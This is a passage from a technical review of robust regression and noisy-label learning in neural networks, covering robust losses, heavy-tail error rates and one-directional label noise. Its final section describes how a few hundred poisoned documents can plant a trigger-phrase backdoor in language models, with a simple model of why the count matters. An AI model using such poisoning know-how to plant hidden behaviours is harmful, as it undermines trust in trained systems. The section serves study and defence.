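Ghosh and Jana used smaller outliers and many more data sets, 1,000 for each function and contamination level. They trained networks on seven functions with one to seven inputs, using 100 to 800 examples, of which they corrupted 10%, 20% or 30%. They used ReLU for four functions, the logistic function for two and GELU for one. Because they used only one activation for each function, the experiment can't isolate the activation's effect.

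We can check the claim that activations give no protection against bad responses. For four of the functions, the good responses have noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the bad ones have errors centred at 2. A least-squares fit should follow the average response, which rises by 2ε when a share ε of the responses is bad. The expected squared error on clean test data is therefore about (2ε)² + 0.01, where 0.01 is the variance of the noise in the test responses.

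| Share of bad responses | Expected error | ReLU, 1 layer | ReLU, 5 layers | Logistic, one input | Logistic, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.240 | 0.202 |
| 30% | 0.37 | 0.387 | 0.410 | 0.463 | 0.402 |

Least-squares networks with both kinds of activation follow the average closely. The extra error is random variation, largest for the function with only 151 examples. For a fifth function, the bad responses had errors centred at zero, so they did not shift the average. With 30% contamination, the least-squares error for this function was about five times the clean error, compared with 33 times for the one-layer ReLU network in the table.

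The next table compares the losses on three other combinations of network and contamination. The first is the five-layer ReLU network, with 10,351 parameters and 800 examples. The second is a GELU network with 121 parameters and 200 examples, in which the bad examples have inputs up to ten times the normal range and responses centred at 10. The third is a three-layer ReLU network with 2,011 parameters, 200 examples, seven inputs and noise of variance 1.

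| Loss | Five-layer ReLU, clean | Five-layer ReLU, 30% bad | GELU, clean | GELU, 30% bad | Three-layer ReLU, clean | Three-layer ReLU, 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0126 | 0.410 | 0.0048 | 0.230 | 2.78 | 23.3 |
| Absolute | 0.0137 | 0.026 | 0.0052 | 0.220 | 2.12 | 14.4 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.067 | 0.0044 | 0.224 | 2.24 | 16.6 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.018 | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
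| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.315 | 0.0042 | 0.091 | 2.55 | 19.2 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.014 | 0.0045 | 0.008 | 2.16 | 3.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.015 | 0.0058 | 0.010 | 2.38 | 4.0 |
| β = 1 | 0.0164 | 0.016 | 0.0118 | 0.019 | 2.83 | 4.8 |

When only the responses are corrupted, the absolute and Huber losses remove most of the damage in the five-layer network. When the inputs are extreme as well, these losses are hardly better than the squared loss, because capping the loss derivative doesn't limit the parameter gradient. The redescending losses give much smaller errors, as expected for extreme inputs whose responses lie far from the fit. No network with a bounded activation was trained on data with these input outliers, so the experiment doesn't show whether Huber's loss would be enough with such an activation.

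### Why a small β fails at 20% contamination

At β = 0.1, the β-divergence loss works at 10% contamination but gives little protection at 30%. The theorem's breakdown point of 50% covers outliers that go to infinity, but the outliers here are only about 2 from the true function. The failure can be predicted from the loss function. For the one-layer ReLU network with 20% of the errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the lowest loss at the true function is −9.51, leaving out constants, with σ at about 0.11. Raising the whole curve by 0.29 and setting σ to 0.8 lowers the loss to −9.67, so minimising the loss favours a fit that treats the outliers as part of the noise.

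| Share of bad responses | Shift that minimises the loss | Expected error | Error in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.291 |

More distant outliers would do less harm here, because a compromise would need a larger σ to cover them, which would raise its loss. With the outliers centred at 20 instead of 2, the true function has the lower loss again. With a small β, the errors that matter are therefore moderate ones that a wide noise distribution can cover.

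With β = 0.3, the true function has the lower loss even at 30% contamination, and the five-layer network's error was 0.014. The one-layer network's error, however, was 0.022 with β = 0.3 and 0.013 with β = 0.5. This agrees with Ghosh and Jana's observation that heavier contamination calls for a larger β.

### The cost on clean data

For the five-layer network, β = 0.3 raised the test error on clean data by 4% compared with least squares, β = 0.5 by 10% and β = 1 by 30%. These percentages understate the loss of accuracy, because 0.01 of each error is noise in the test responses that no method can predict. Without that noise, the error was 0.0026 for least squares and 0.0064 for β = 1, about 2.5 times as much. Theory gives a factor of 1.54 for estimating the centre of normal data with β = 1, so this network lost more accuracy than the simple case suggests.

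In other networks, a robust loss improved the fit on clean data. For the seven-input function, the test error was 2.16 with β = 0.3 and 2.78 with the squared loss. The squared-loss network had a training error of 0.023, far below the noise variance of 1, so it had mostly fitted the noise. Always predicting the true average of the responses would give a test error of about 2.6, so most of these networks had learned little about the function, and some did worse than this constant prediction.

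### Networks with more parameters than examples

The seven-input function is also the closest test of what happens when a network can fit every response. With 30% outliers, Huber's loss gave a training error of 0.028 after the largest 30% of errors were trimmed. The network therefore fitted most of the responses almost exactly, including their noise, and its error of 16.6 on clean test data suggests that it fitted many of the outliers too. This agrees with the earlier argument that capping an outlier's pull doesn't stop a flexible network from fitting it.

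With β = 0.3, the trimmed training error was 0.138 and the test error was 3.1. In a network this flexible, the global minimum of this loss also fits the outliers, so the better result must come from the path of training, as expected from the redescending pull described earlier. The five-layer network had 13 parameters per example but still did not fit all the training data. Its trimmed training error was 0.304 under the squared loss with 30% outliers.

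Tukey's loss failed on this function even without outliers, with a test error of 13.7, close to the 14.5 a network would get by always predicting zero. On most of the other functions, it performed closest to the β-divergence loss. Okuno and Yagishita also found large differences between runs with Tukey's loss, so its results seem to depend on the starting point and the threshold as much as on the share of outliers.

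Trimming did much worse in Ghosh and Jana's experiments than in the earlier ones. For several functions, their trimmed squared loss had almost exactly the same errors as the ordinary squared loss at every contamination level, for example 0.4102 for both in the five-layer network. They used a rule from Rusiecki to choose how many examples to keep, and the matching errors suggest that it kept nearly all of them. Werner, as well as Beliakov and colleagues, fixed the amount of trimming in advance or tied it to the median residual, and got good results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against trimming itself.

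### Real data without planted outliers

Ghosh and Jana also predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections, the strength of concrete and house prices in Boston. They used networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 21 ReLU nodes and added no outliers to the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, they predicted each tenth of the data with a network trained on the other nine tenths. They then dropped the largest 20% of the squared errors and averaged the rest.

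| Loss | Wing noise (× 100) | Concrete strength | House prices (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.145 | 14.04 | 0.172 |
| Absolute | 0.126 | 11.63 | 0.153 |
| Huber | 0.125 | 12.37 | 0.157 |
| Tukey | 0.114 | 12.08 | 0.150 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.113 | 11.45 | 0.144 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 10.95 | 0.145 |
| β = 1 | 0.142 | 13.93 | 0.172 |

The best β reduced the error by 22% for wing noise and concrete and by 16% for house prices. Ghosh and Jana take the improvement from robust losses as a sign that the data contain outliers. The trimmed score can't establish that, because it favours methods that fit most of the data well, even if they fit the rest badly. Training with the squared loss can reduce the errors on difficult examples too, but this doesn't improve the score if those examples fall in the dropped 20%. An unusually high house price may be correct, and a buyer or tax office would then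 want the network to predict it.

The comparison also tries five values of β for the β-divergence loss and reports the best one, but it uses only one standard threshold each for Huber's and Tukey's losses. That β was selected by cross-validation on the same score that is reported, so the reported gain is slightly optimistic. With β fixed at 0.3 in advance, the β-divergence loss would still have beaten the squared, Huber and Tukey losses on all three data sets, although by less than 1% for Tukey's loss on wing noise.

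## How accurately can ReLU networks learn from heavy-tailed or corrupted responses?

Statistical theory can describe how fast the error falls as the data grow, whereas a breakdown point shows only whether an estimate stays finite, and the experiments above measure the error only for particular functions and sample sizes. Rare large errors in the responses slow this decrease for ReLU networks trained with the squared loss. Huber's loss recovers part of the lost speed, or all of it if the noise is symmetric. If a fixed share of the data is arbitrarily wrong, the error may not fall to zero, but a suitable estimator can keep it roughly proportional to that share. Most of these guarantees apply to the network with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find.

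### The rate with well-behaved noise

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, studied responses of the form y = f₀(x) + ε, where the d inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the noise ε is standard normal. If f₀ has smoothness β, meaning roughly that it has β bounded derivatives, the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee falls like

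n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

With β = 2 and one input variable, this is n^(−0.8), so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 18 times as much data. With ten input variables, it takes about 3,200 times as much.

Many functions of ten inputs are simpler than that. For example, a sum of ten curves, one for each input, involves only functions of one variable and addition. Schmidt-Hieber proved that ReLU networks can exploit such structure. If f₀ is a composition of simpler functions, the function with the slowest rate sets the overall rate, and the number of variables it depends on replaces d. For the sum of ten curves with β = 2, the error again falls like n^(−0.8), up to powers of log n. No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

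The proof uses two properties of ReLU. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so extra layers can pass a signal on unchanged. ReLU networks can also approximate smooth functions with all weights between −1 and 1. By contrast, the classical construction for a smooth activation σ computes x² by taking differences of σ at points a small distance h apart and dividing by h²σ″. With tanh and h = 0.01, the output weights exceed 10,000. These advantages concern accuracy on clean data, not outliers.

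### Heavy tails and contamination

Noise is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not negligible. Heaviness is usually measured by the highest power p for which the p-th moment, the average of abs(ε)^p, is finite. Normal noise has finite moments of every order. If only moments up to the p-th are finite, the largest of n noise values can be on the order of n^(1/p). For n = 10,000, that is 100 if p = 2 and 10 if p = 4.

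Heavy-tailed noise can look like contamination, but the correct estimate differs. Suppose a model with only a bias term is fitted to noise that equals 10 with probability 1% and −0.101 otherwise, so that its mean is zero. If the large values are real, such as rare expensive insurance claims, the model should learn the mean of all the responses. Least squares does this, but Huber's loss with δ = 1 gives an estimate 0.091 too low even with unlimited data. If the large values are recording errors, the correct answer is −0.101, and Huber's loss is off by 0.010 while least squares is off by 0.101.

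Under heavy tails, unlike under contamination, more data therefore do remove the error of least squares, but only slowly.

### Losses with a bounded derivative

Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, analysed ReLU networks trained with any loss whose derivative is bounded, which includes the absolute, Huber, Cauchy and Tukey losses. They assume only that the responses have a finite p-th moment for some p above 1. Their measure of error is the excess risk, the network's expected loss on new data minus that of the best possible function. If the best function changes by at most a multiple of ‖x − x′‖^α between any two inputs, with α between 0 and 1, the excess risk falls at least as fast as

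n^(−(1 − 1/p)·α/(d + α)),

up to constants. For d = 1, α = 1 and p = 2, this is n^(−1/4). It improves to n^(−1/3) if the excess risk is roughly quadratic near the best function.

This bound does not show that robust losses help, because it gives a slower rate than the one for least squares, as Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022) point out in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*. Their own result for least squares gives a squared error of n^(−0.4) in the same example. The bound's dependence on p may also come from the method of proof. When the derivative of the loss is at most λ, the losses of two candidate functions at one example differ by at most λ times the distance between their predictions, however extreme the response is, so the size of the noise should matter much less than the bound suggests.

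The experiments by Shen and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 256 nodes on 512 examples and repeated each setting ten times. The table gives the average excess squared error for a step function with one input. In the last row, a fifth of the noise values have standard deviation 100 and the rest have standard deviation 1.

| Noise | Squared loss | Absolute | Huber | Cauchy | Tukey |
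|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.5 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 29.6 | 166 |
| Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 28.6 | 172 |
| Cauchy distribution | 215 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 26.7 | 184 |
| 20% with standard deviation 100 | 103 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 24.6 | 164 |

Cauchy noise has no mean, so it violates even the assumption that p exceeds 1. The absolute and Huber losses still did almost as well with it as with normal noise. Tukey's loss failed even with normal noise, probably because of its fixed threshold of 4.685, as in Werner's simulation.

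Only the comparisons between losses are informative here. On the step function as printed, always predicting zero would give an error of about 6, so the experiments probably used a rescaled version. The networks have about 264,000 parameters, while the theorem requires a network whose complexity is at most about twice the number of examples. All the noise distributions are symmetric, so the robust losses avoid the bias described above. Shen and colleagues note that they address outliers only in the responses, not in the inputs.

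### What heavy tails cost, and what Huber's loss recovers

Fan and colleagues worked out exactly how much heavy-tailed noise increases the error of ReLU networks, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the inputs lie between 0 and 1, that the noise has mean zero and a finite p-th moment with p at least 2, and that a known constant bounds f₀. The network's output is cut off at that constant, so functional breakdown is impossible and the analysis concerns only the size of the error.

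Let N be the width of the network, L its depth and τ the threshold of Huber's loss, called δ above. The root mean squared distance between the fitted function and f₀ is then at most of the order of

(NL)^(−2γ) + τ^(1−p) + min{(NL/√n)·√τ, (NL/√n)^(1−1/p)},

where γ is the smoothness divided by the number of variables in the slowest link of f₀. The first term is the error of the best network of that size. The second is the bias from capping asymmetric noise, which shrinks as the cap rises. The last is the random error, which grows with the size of the network and with τ until it reaches the value for least squares.

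Fan and colleagues let τ grow with the sample size to balance the bias against the random error, and call the result the adaptive Huber estimator. Choosing the network size to balance the remaining terms gives an error of

n^(−γν/(2γ + ν)),

where ν is 1 for normal noise, 1 − 1/p for least squares under heavy tails and 1 − 1/(2p − 1) for the adaptive Huber estimator. The table works this out for γ = 2, for example a curve with two derivatives and one input. The last column does not depend on the unknown constants, but it ignores the logarithmic factors.

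| Noise | Loss | ν | Error falls like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | squared | 1 | n^(−0.40) | 5.7 times as much |
| Finite 4th moment | squared | 3/4 | n^(−0.32) | 9.0 times |
| Finite 4th moment | adaptive Huber | 6/7 | n^(−0.35) | 7.1 times |
| Finite 2nd moment | squared | 1/2 | n^(−0.22) | 22.6 times |
| Finite 2nd moment | adaptive Huber | 2/3 | n^(−0.29) | 11.3 times |
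| Symmetric, finite mean | Huber, fixed threshold | 1 | n^(−0.40) | 5.7 times |

When only the second moment is finite, the adaptive Huber estimator needs half as much data as least squares, but still twice as much as it would with normal noise. If the noise is symmetric, Huber's loss with a fixed threshold needs no more data than with normal noise, even when the variance is infinite. Symmetry does not help least squares. Least squares is also less reliable from one data set to the next, because the probability of an error D times larger than the typical one falls only like D^(−2p), while for the adaptive Huber estimator it falls exponentially.

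These rates describe a trend but do not bound the error at ordinary sample sizes. The theorem uses (log⁶ n)/n instead of 1/n, and this ratio stays above 1 until n reaches about 24 million.

### How fitting outliers distorts the rest of the function

In linear regression, least squares converges at the same rate as its robust alternatives if the noise variance is finite. Fan and colleagues attribute the slower rate of least squares with neural networks to the networks' ability to fit isolated points with sharp spikes.

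Suppose the true function is zero and all 10,000 responses are zero except for 100 outliers of ±10. A network whose output is limited to [−1, 1] can put a spike of height ±1 at each outlier, matching its sign, and equal a constant u everywhere else. Under the loss r²/2, each spike lowers the loss at its outlier from 50 to 40.5, for a total reduction of 950. The constant adds 9,900·u²/2 at the other points. For u up to about 0.44, the spiked function has a lower training loss than the true function, although it is wrong by u almost everywhere.

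As in the earlier example of a narrow peak, the spikes here do little harm on average, but the loss they save at the outliers can offset the loss from an error everywhere else. With Huber's loss at τ = 2, a spike saves only 2 at each outlier, so the largest error that this saving can offset falls from 0.44 to 0.20.

The spiked function with u = 0.44 has an average loss 0.095 above the minimum, and the same spikes with u = 0 would have a lower loss. The argument therefore shows that a network with nearly minimal loss can be badly wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the lower bound only for approximate minimisers, which they think is a limitation of their technique.

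A bounded activation would not remove the problem, because the outliers here are in the responses and the difference between two steep logistic nodes also makes a narrow spike. Limiting how sharply the function can change is more promising. Fan and colleagues cite a result of Kuchibhotla and Patra that least squares over smooth functions keeps the full rate if p is at least 2 + d/β, which is 2.5 for a curve with two derivatives. Fan and colleagues leave open whether a network with a limited slope can approximate f₀ well enough to match this rate, and note that no efficient algorithm is known for training under such a limit. The variation penalty of Okuno and Yagishita addresses the same weakness, but their theorem does not give a rate.

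### A share of arbitrary outliers

*Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, 2023) allows a fixed share of the errors to be arbitrarily large, which finite-moment assumptions rule out. The method models the response at input x as normal with mean f(x) and a known standard deviation σ, but the guarantee still holds when some of the data depart from that model.

Chen's estimator compares candidate functions in pairs. An example's score for g against f is 1 if its response is closer to g(x) than to f(x) and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that the response would be closer to g(x) if f were true. Suppose f(x) = 0, g(x) = 1 and σ = 1. A response of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 for g, and so does a response of a million. A response of 0.4 scores −0.31. The scores average zero if f is true and 0.38 if g is true. For each candidate, the estimator finds the highest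 total score of any rival against it, then selects the candidate for which this maximum is smallest.

The subtracted probability is at most one half, so each score lies between −0.5 and 1, and corrupting 1% of the examples changes any average score by at most 0.015. This bound holds for corrupted inputs as well as corrupted responses. An enormous input counts no more than any other, even in a ReLU network with unbounded weights, because the votes do not involve the parameter gradient.

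The resulting error is at most a constant times

(share of corrupted data) + (distance from f₀ to the nearest network) + √(V/n),

where V measures the complexity of the network class and grows with its depth and width. When the model is correct, this gives the best possible rate for smooth functions and for chains of them. With unlimited data and a network class that contains f₀, Chen's constants imply that 1% corruption causes an average error of at most 0.064σ, and 10% at most 0.64σ. For small shares this compares well with the line estimates discussed earlier, whose worst error grows with the square root of the share.

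The averages count the error at each input as at most about 2.5σ. The link between the votes and the average error is correct when this cap is applied at each input. Chen instead applies the cap to the average, and that version is false for a function with one tall, narrow peak. Because of the cap at each input, the guarantee limits the share of inputs where the function is far off, but it doesn't limit how far off the function can be there unless the network's output is bounded.

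Chen also compares the method with ρ-estimation, an earlier method whose guarantee depends on the square root of the contaminated share. With 10,000 examples, the vote-based guarantee stays close to its clean value while the share is well below 1%, but the ρ-estimation guarantee starts to worsen at about 0.1%. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so this comparison doesn't prove that ρ-estimates are less accurate.

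The guarantee has other weaknesses. Its explicit constants are so large that it is uninformative with fewer than 112,000 examples per unit of V. It also counts heavy-tailed noise as a departure from the model, which adds a term to the bound that does not shrink with more data. Student's t noise with two degrees of freedom differs from standard normal noise by about 0.14 in total variation, the measure that the theorem uses. The theorem multiplies this by three, so its bound never falls below 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, the votes are step functions of the weights, with zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot optimise them directly.

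### One neuron with adversarially corrupted responses

For a single neuron σ(w·x), guarantees exist for gradient descent itself. The usual setting lets an adversary see the inputs and then change the responses arbitrarily. Let OPT be the lowest mean squared error that any weight vector w* achieves on the corrupted data. The aim is to find weights whose error is at most a constant times OPT.

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, achieved this for ReLU and logistic neurons when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, such as the normal distribution. They ran gradient descent on the squared loss, adding a penalty in some cases. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, obtained a constant factor under much weaker conditions on the inputs, for a family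 of activations including ReLU.

A short calculation for ReLU shows why an unbounded activation helps. Suppose the inputs are symmetric about zero and equally spread in all directions, with mean square 1 in each. Replace the squared loss by the convex loss whose gradient is the average of (σ(w·x) − y)x, which is the usual gradient without the factor σ′. Let e be the difference between the corrupted response and σ(w*·x), so that the average of e² is OPT. The slope of the loss in the direction w − w* is then

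average of (σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))·(w − w*)·x, minus average of e·(w − w*)·x.

For ReLU, adding the values of the first product at x and −x gives ((w − w*)·x)², so its average is ‖w − w*‖²/2. The average of the second product is at most √OPT·‖w − w*‖. If ‖w − w*‖ is more than 2√OPT, the slope is positive, so descent moves w closer to w*. When descent stops, w is within 2√OPT of w*, so the mean squared error is at most (1 + √2)²·OPT, or about 5.8 times OPT.

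The good examples pull w back toward w* in proportion to its distance from w*, because half of the inputs always lie on the rising side of the ReLU. A logistic neuron with large weights lacks this pull. With one standard normal input x and w* = 100, the logistic neuron is almost a step function. If 0.00005x is added to every response, gradient descent on the same convex loss settles at w = 200, and the root mean squared error of the predictions is 0.017, about 340 times the size of the corruption. With the same corruption, a ReLU neuron would settle at w = 100.0001.

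This is consistent with the argument that bounded activations protect against extreme inputs. Saturation removes the leverage of both good and bad examples, which helps when the inputs contain outliers but hurts when the inputs are clean and the adversary controls only the responses.

Outliers can raise OPT much more for a ReLU neuron than for a logistic one. Suppose w* = 1 and one example in 10,000 has input 1,000 and response 0. With w = 1, a ReLU neuron has an error of 1,000 on that example, which adds 100 to the mean squared error. A guarantee of 5.8 times such a value is useless, and the trained weight falls to about 0.005. A logistic neuron has an error of only 1 there, which adds 0.0001. The convex loss, however, omits the slope σ′, so the outlier's gradient is proportional to its input and saturation no longer limits its influence.

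A single response of one million in a sample of 10,000 can raise OPT by up to 100 million, so the guarantee gives no protection against breakdown under the squared loss. Ordinary noise also counts towards OPT. If the noise has variance 1, OPT is about 1 and the error bound never falls below about 1, although least squares would find w* with enough data. In the calculation above, ordinary noise has no effect in large samples because it averages out against the inputs.

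### The best fit and the trained network

The results for whole networks assume that training comes close to the lowest possible training loss. Schmidt-Hieber calls the gap between the achieved loss and this minimum Δₙ. He proves that once Δₙ exceeds the statistical rate, the mean squared prediction error is bounded above and below by constant multiples of Δₙ, so the error rate must depend on it. Fan and colleagues include a similar term for incomplete training in their bounds, while Shen and colleagues assume the exact minimum. Schmidt-Hieber cites only a heuristic argument that gradient descent might end near the minimum, and leaves open how large Δₙ is for standard training methods.

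This lower bound applies to Schmidt-Hieber's networks, which may have many potential weights but have far fewer nonzero weights than training examples. Such a network cannot fit all the noise, so a training loss well above the minimum means that it has missed part of f₀. A dense network that can fit every error has a minimum training loss of zero, so even f₀ has a gap as large as the noise variance, and the bound does not apply. Early stopping, which deliberately leaves the training loss high, can therefore improve a dense network's predictions without contradicting the bound.

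The best network is even smaller when the tails are heavier. For a function with γ = 0.2, such as a general function of ten inputs with two derivatives, the best value of NL under least squares grows like n^0.36 with normal noise and n^0.28 when only the second moment is finite. These rates do not apply to most of the networks in the experiments above, which have many more weights than examples. No theorem described here gives the error that gradient descent reaches in such networks when the responses are heavy-tailed.

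## Does tolerance depend on the corruption being random?

Tolerance depends largely on the corruption being random. Tahmassebpur and colleagues showed that networks can learn from images in which random values make up more than 90% of the input, and Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on labels of which nearly nine in ten were wrong. Yet no regression estimator of the usual kind remains reliable when half of the data are bad. These results are compatible because the 50% limit concerns bad data that consistently point to the same wrong answer, which random errors do not. Consistent errors can make a model learn the wrong answer even when they affect much less than half of the data, if they are concentrated on one kind of input.

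### Why one half is the limit

A training set could have 100 examples spread over the same inputs, with 50 following a function f and 50 following another function g. The true function could be f, with the 50 responses that follow g corrupted, or the reverse. A training method receives the same data in both cases, so it returns the same network. At an input where f and g differ by 1,000, that network is off by at least 500 in one of the two cases. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives the same example for estimating a mean. If the fake half of the data is a shifted copy of the real half, no method can tell which half is real.

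Davies and Gather turned this into a theorem about equivariant estimates, those that shift with the data. Existing regression methods typically have this property, as *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) notes. Oja (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, puts the argument for the centre of 2k numbers into one equation:

T(x₁ + c, …, x_k + c, x_{k+1}, …, x_{2k}) − T(x₁, …, x_k, x_{k+1} − c, …, x_{2k} − c) = c.

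The first data set is the second with c added to every value, so the two estimates must differ by c. Each data set differs from the original in only half of its values. At least one of the two estimates is therefore c/2 or more away from the original estimate, and c can be arbitrarily large. The same proof works for a line through the origin if one adds c·x to half of the responses.

The proof requires the corrupted values to be an exact shifted copy of the good ones. Davies and Gather give the example of the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and the same three values increased by a huge amount λ. Every equivariant estimate breaks down on this sample. If 1.5 + λ is changed to 1.51 + λ, they can easily construct an equivariant estimate that does not break down, although the median still does. They add that one may be able to find a small set of points lying close to a straight line even when 99% of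 the data are noise.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten lie exactly on y = x, and the other 990 have random responses between −10 and 10. A computer can search the roughly 500,000 lines that join two points and count the points within 0.001 of each line. By a rough calculation, the chance that the noise alone produces a line with ten such points is about one in ten million, so the search finds y = x. But if ten of the bad points, just 1% of the data, lay on y = −x, the search would return both lines and give no reason to prefer either.

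### The vote count when the errors agree

Label noise works the same way. In the earlier count for ten classes, the right class received about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong class about 10. If the 90 wrong labels were all for the same class, that class would have 90 labels and the right class 11.

Let w be the share of wrong labels among the images of one class, and let q be the fraction of those wrong labels that name the most common wrong class. The right class has a share 1 − w of the labels, and the most common wrong class has a share qw. The two shares are equal when w = 1/(1 + q).

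| Fraction of the wrong labels that name one class | Share of wrong labels at which that class draws level |
|---|---|
| 1/9 (spread evenly) | 90% |
| 1/4 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 67% |
| all | 50% |

These shares apply within each class, not to the whole data set. With ten equal classes, giving 51% of one class's images the same wrong label corrupts only 5.1% of all labels, yet a network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will get that class wrong. A flexible regression function has the same weakness. If f and g agree at 90% of the inputs, an adversary need only corrupt half of the remaining 10% to make them indistinguishable.

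The classical breakdown point can miss such failures in classification. Davies and Gather describe an estimate for logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, that stays finite as long as a handful of good examples remain. Flipping every label changes the sign of every weight, which reverses all of the estimate's decisions without making the weights any larger.

### One-directional label noise on photographs

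Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, compared the two kinds of label noise on CIFAR-10. For one-directional noise, they relabelled a share of the trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, cats as dogs, and deer as horses, and left the other six classes unchanged. For uniform noise, they replaced a share of all labels with random ones. They trained a small tanh network with each of five losses on 45,000 images and averaged its accuracy on 10,000 clean test images over five runs.

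Their own loss, NBAM for short, is a mixture of two explanations for each label y of an image x:

−log[(1 − π(x))·p(y|x) + π(x)·q(y|x)].

Here p is the ordinary classifier, π(x) is the estimated probability that the label of such an image is wrong, and q gives the labels that wrong ones tend to take. The network learns all three together, without knowing which labels are wrong. For a truck labelled "automobile", the classifier might give that label a probability of 0.02, while π is 0.4 and q gives it 0.9. The two terms are then 0.012 and 0.36, so the estimated probability that the label is wrong is 97%. The example's gradient for the classifier falls to 3% of what it would be under cross-entropy. The loss can't discount every label that the classifier finds unlikely, because the probabilities in q have to add up to 1 over the ten classes.

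The four competing losses were cross-entropy, a Student-t loss (which, like the Cauchy loss, allows for heavy tails), Huber's loss applied to each example's cross-entropy, and generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Label noise | Cross-entropy | Student-t | Huber | GCE | NBAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, 20% | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 86.2 |
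| One direction, 30% | 83.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| One direction, 40% | 78.4 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| One direction, 60% | 63.6 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 |
| Uniform, 20% | 86.2 | 86.8 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Uniform, 40% | 84.8 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| Uniform, 60% | 81.2 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 83.4 |

Uniform noise at 60% makes 54% of all labels wrong, since a tenth of the random labels are right by chance, yet networks trained with cross-entropy still reach 81% accuracy. One-directional noise at 60% makes only 24% of all labels wrong, because it affects four classes out of ten, but accuracy falls to 64% or less. This is close to the score of a classifier that gives every image the most common label for its true class, which would misclassify all four affected classes and score at most 60%.

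With one-directional label noise at a rate of 60%, the three rival robust losses do worse than plain cross-entropy. GCE does worst of all, although it is the best loss under uniform noise at the same rate. This is probably because these losses give less weight to labels that disagree with the network's predictions, and when most truck images are labeled "automobile", those are the correct labels.

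NBAM leads at every one-directional rate from 20% to 60%, but its lead is small at both ends. At 60% it is 0.6 points ahead of cross-entropy, with standard errors of about one point on each figure. The loss cannot overcome the 50% limit because its value does not change if p and q trade places and π becomes 1 − π. It therefore fits the labels equally well whether the majority or the minority are taken to be wrong. It also fits them equally well if p assigns 60% to "truck" and 40% to "automobile", with π at zero. Something like this seems to have happened to the trucks at a rate of 40%, where π stayed low and the classifier learned the wrong labels. For all four affected classes, however, q correctly identified the label that the mislabeled examples were given.

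The test is limited in other ways. The network was given 512 features per image, computed by a larger network already trained on ImageNet, rather than the photographs themselves. Leeney and colleagues did not compare their loss with methods that estimate the flip rates or select trustworthy examples.

### A few deliberately chosen examples

A far smaller share of bad data can do harm if the bad examples all contain something that good examples lack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a fixed number of documents that tied a rare phrase to an unwanted behaviour. In their main experiment, the behaviour was to produce meaningless text whenever the phrase appeared. Every model learned this from 250 documents, but none did from 100. The 250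 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally.

A breakdown point based on the share of bad data does not describe this failure, because the average error hardly changes. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) bounds the increase in error when a classifier is altered to give one fixed answer on every input that contains some feature and is left unchanged on all other inputs. Its error rate rises by at most the probability that an ordinary input contains the feature and should get a different answer. If this is true of one ordinary input in a million, the error rate rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points, even though the altered classifier may be wrong every time on inputs with the feature.

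So few examples are enough because ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, which leaves the bad documents as practically the only evidence about what should follow it.

A one-weight model shows why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data. Suppose a network that already fits the good data gets an extra input, which is 1 in the bad examples and 0 in all others. Its weight, w, starts at 0. Good examples don't change w because their gradient for it is zero. Each bad example has a response that is D too high and moves w by η(D − w) under the squared loss, where η is the step size, so after k bad examples w is D·(1 − (1 − η)ᵏ). If η is 0.01, 100 bad examples bring w to 63% of D and 500 bring it to 99%, whether there are a thousand good examples or a billion. In real networks, many inputs share weights, so good examples can weaken the learned response, but the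 general pattern is the same.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports an independent check in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Over 161 runs, the number of bad examples determined whether a language model acquired a hidden behaviour, and there was no steady trend with their share of the data. 750 bad examples had no effect even when they made up 49% of the data.

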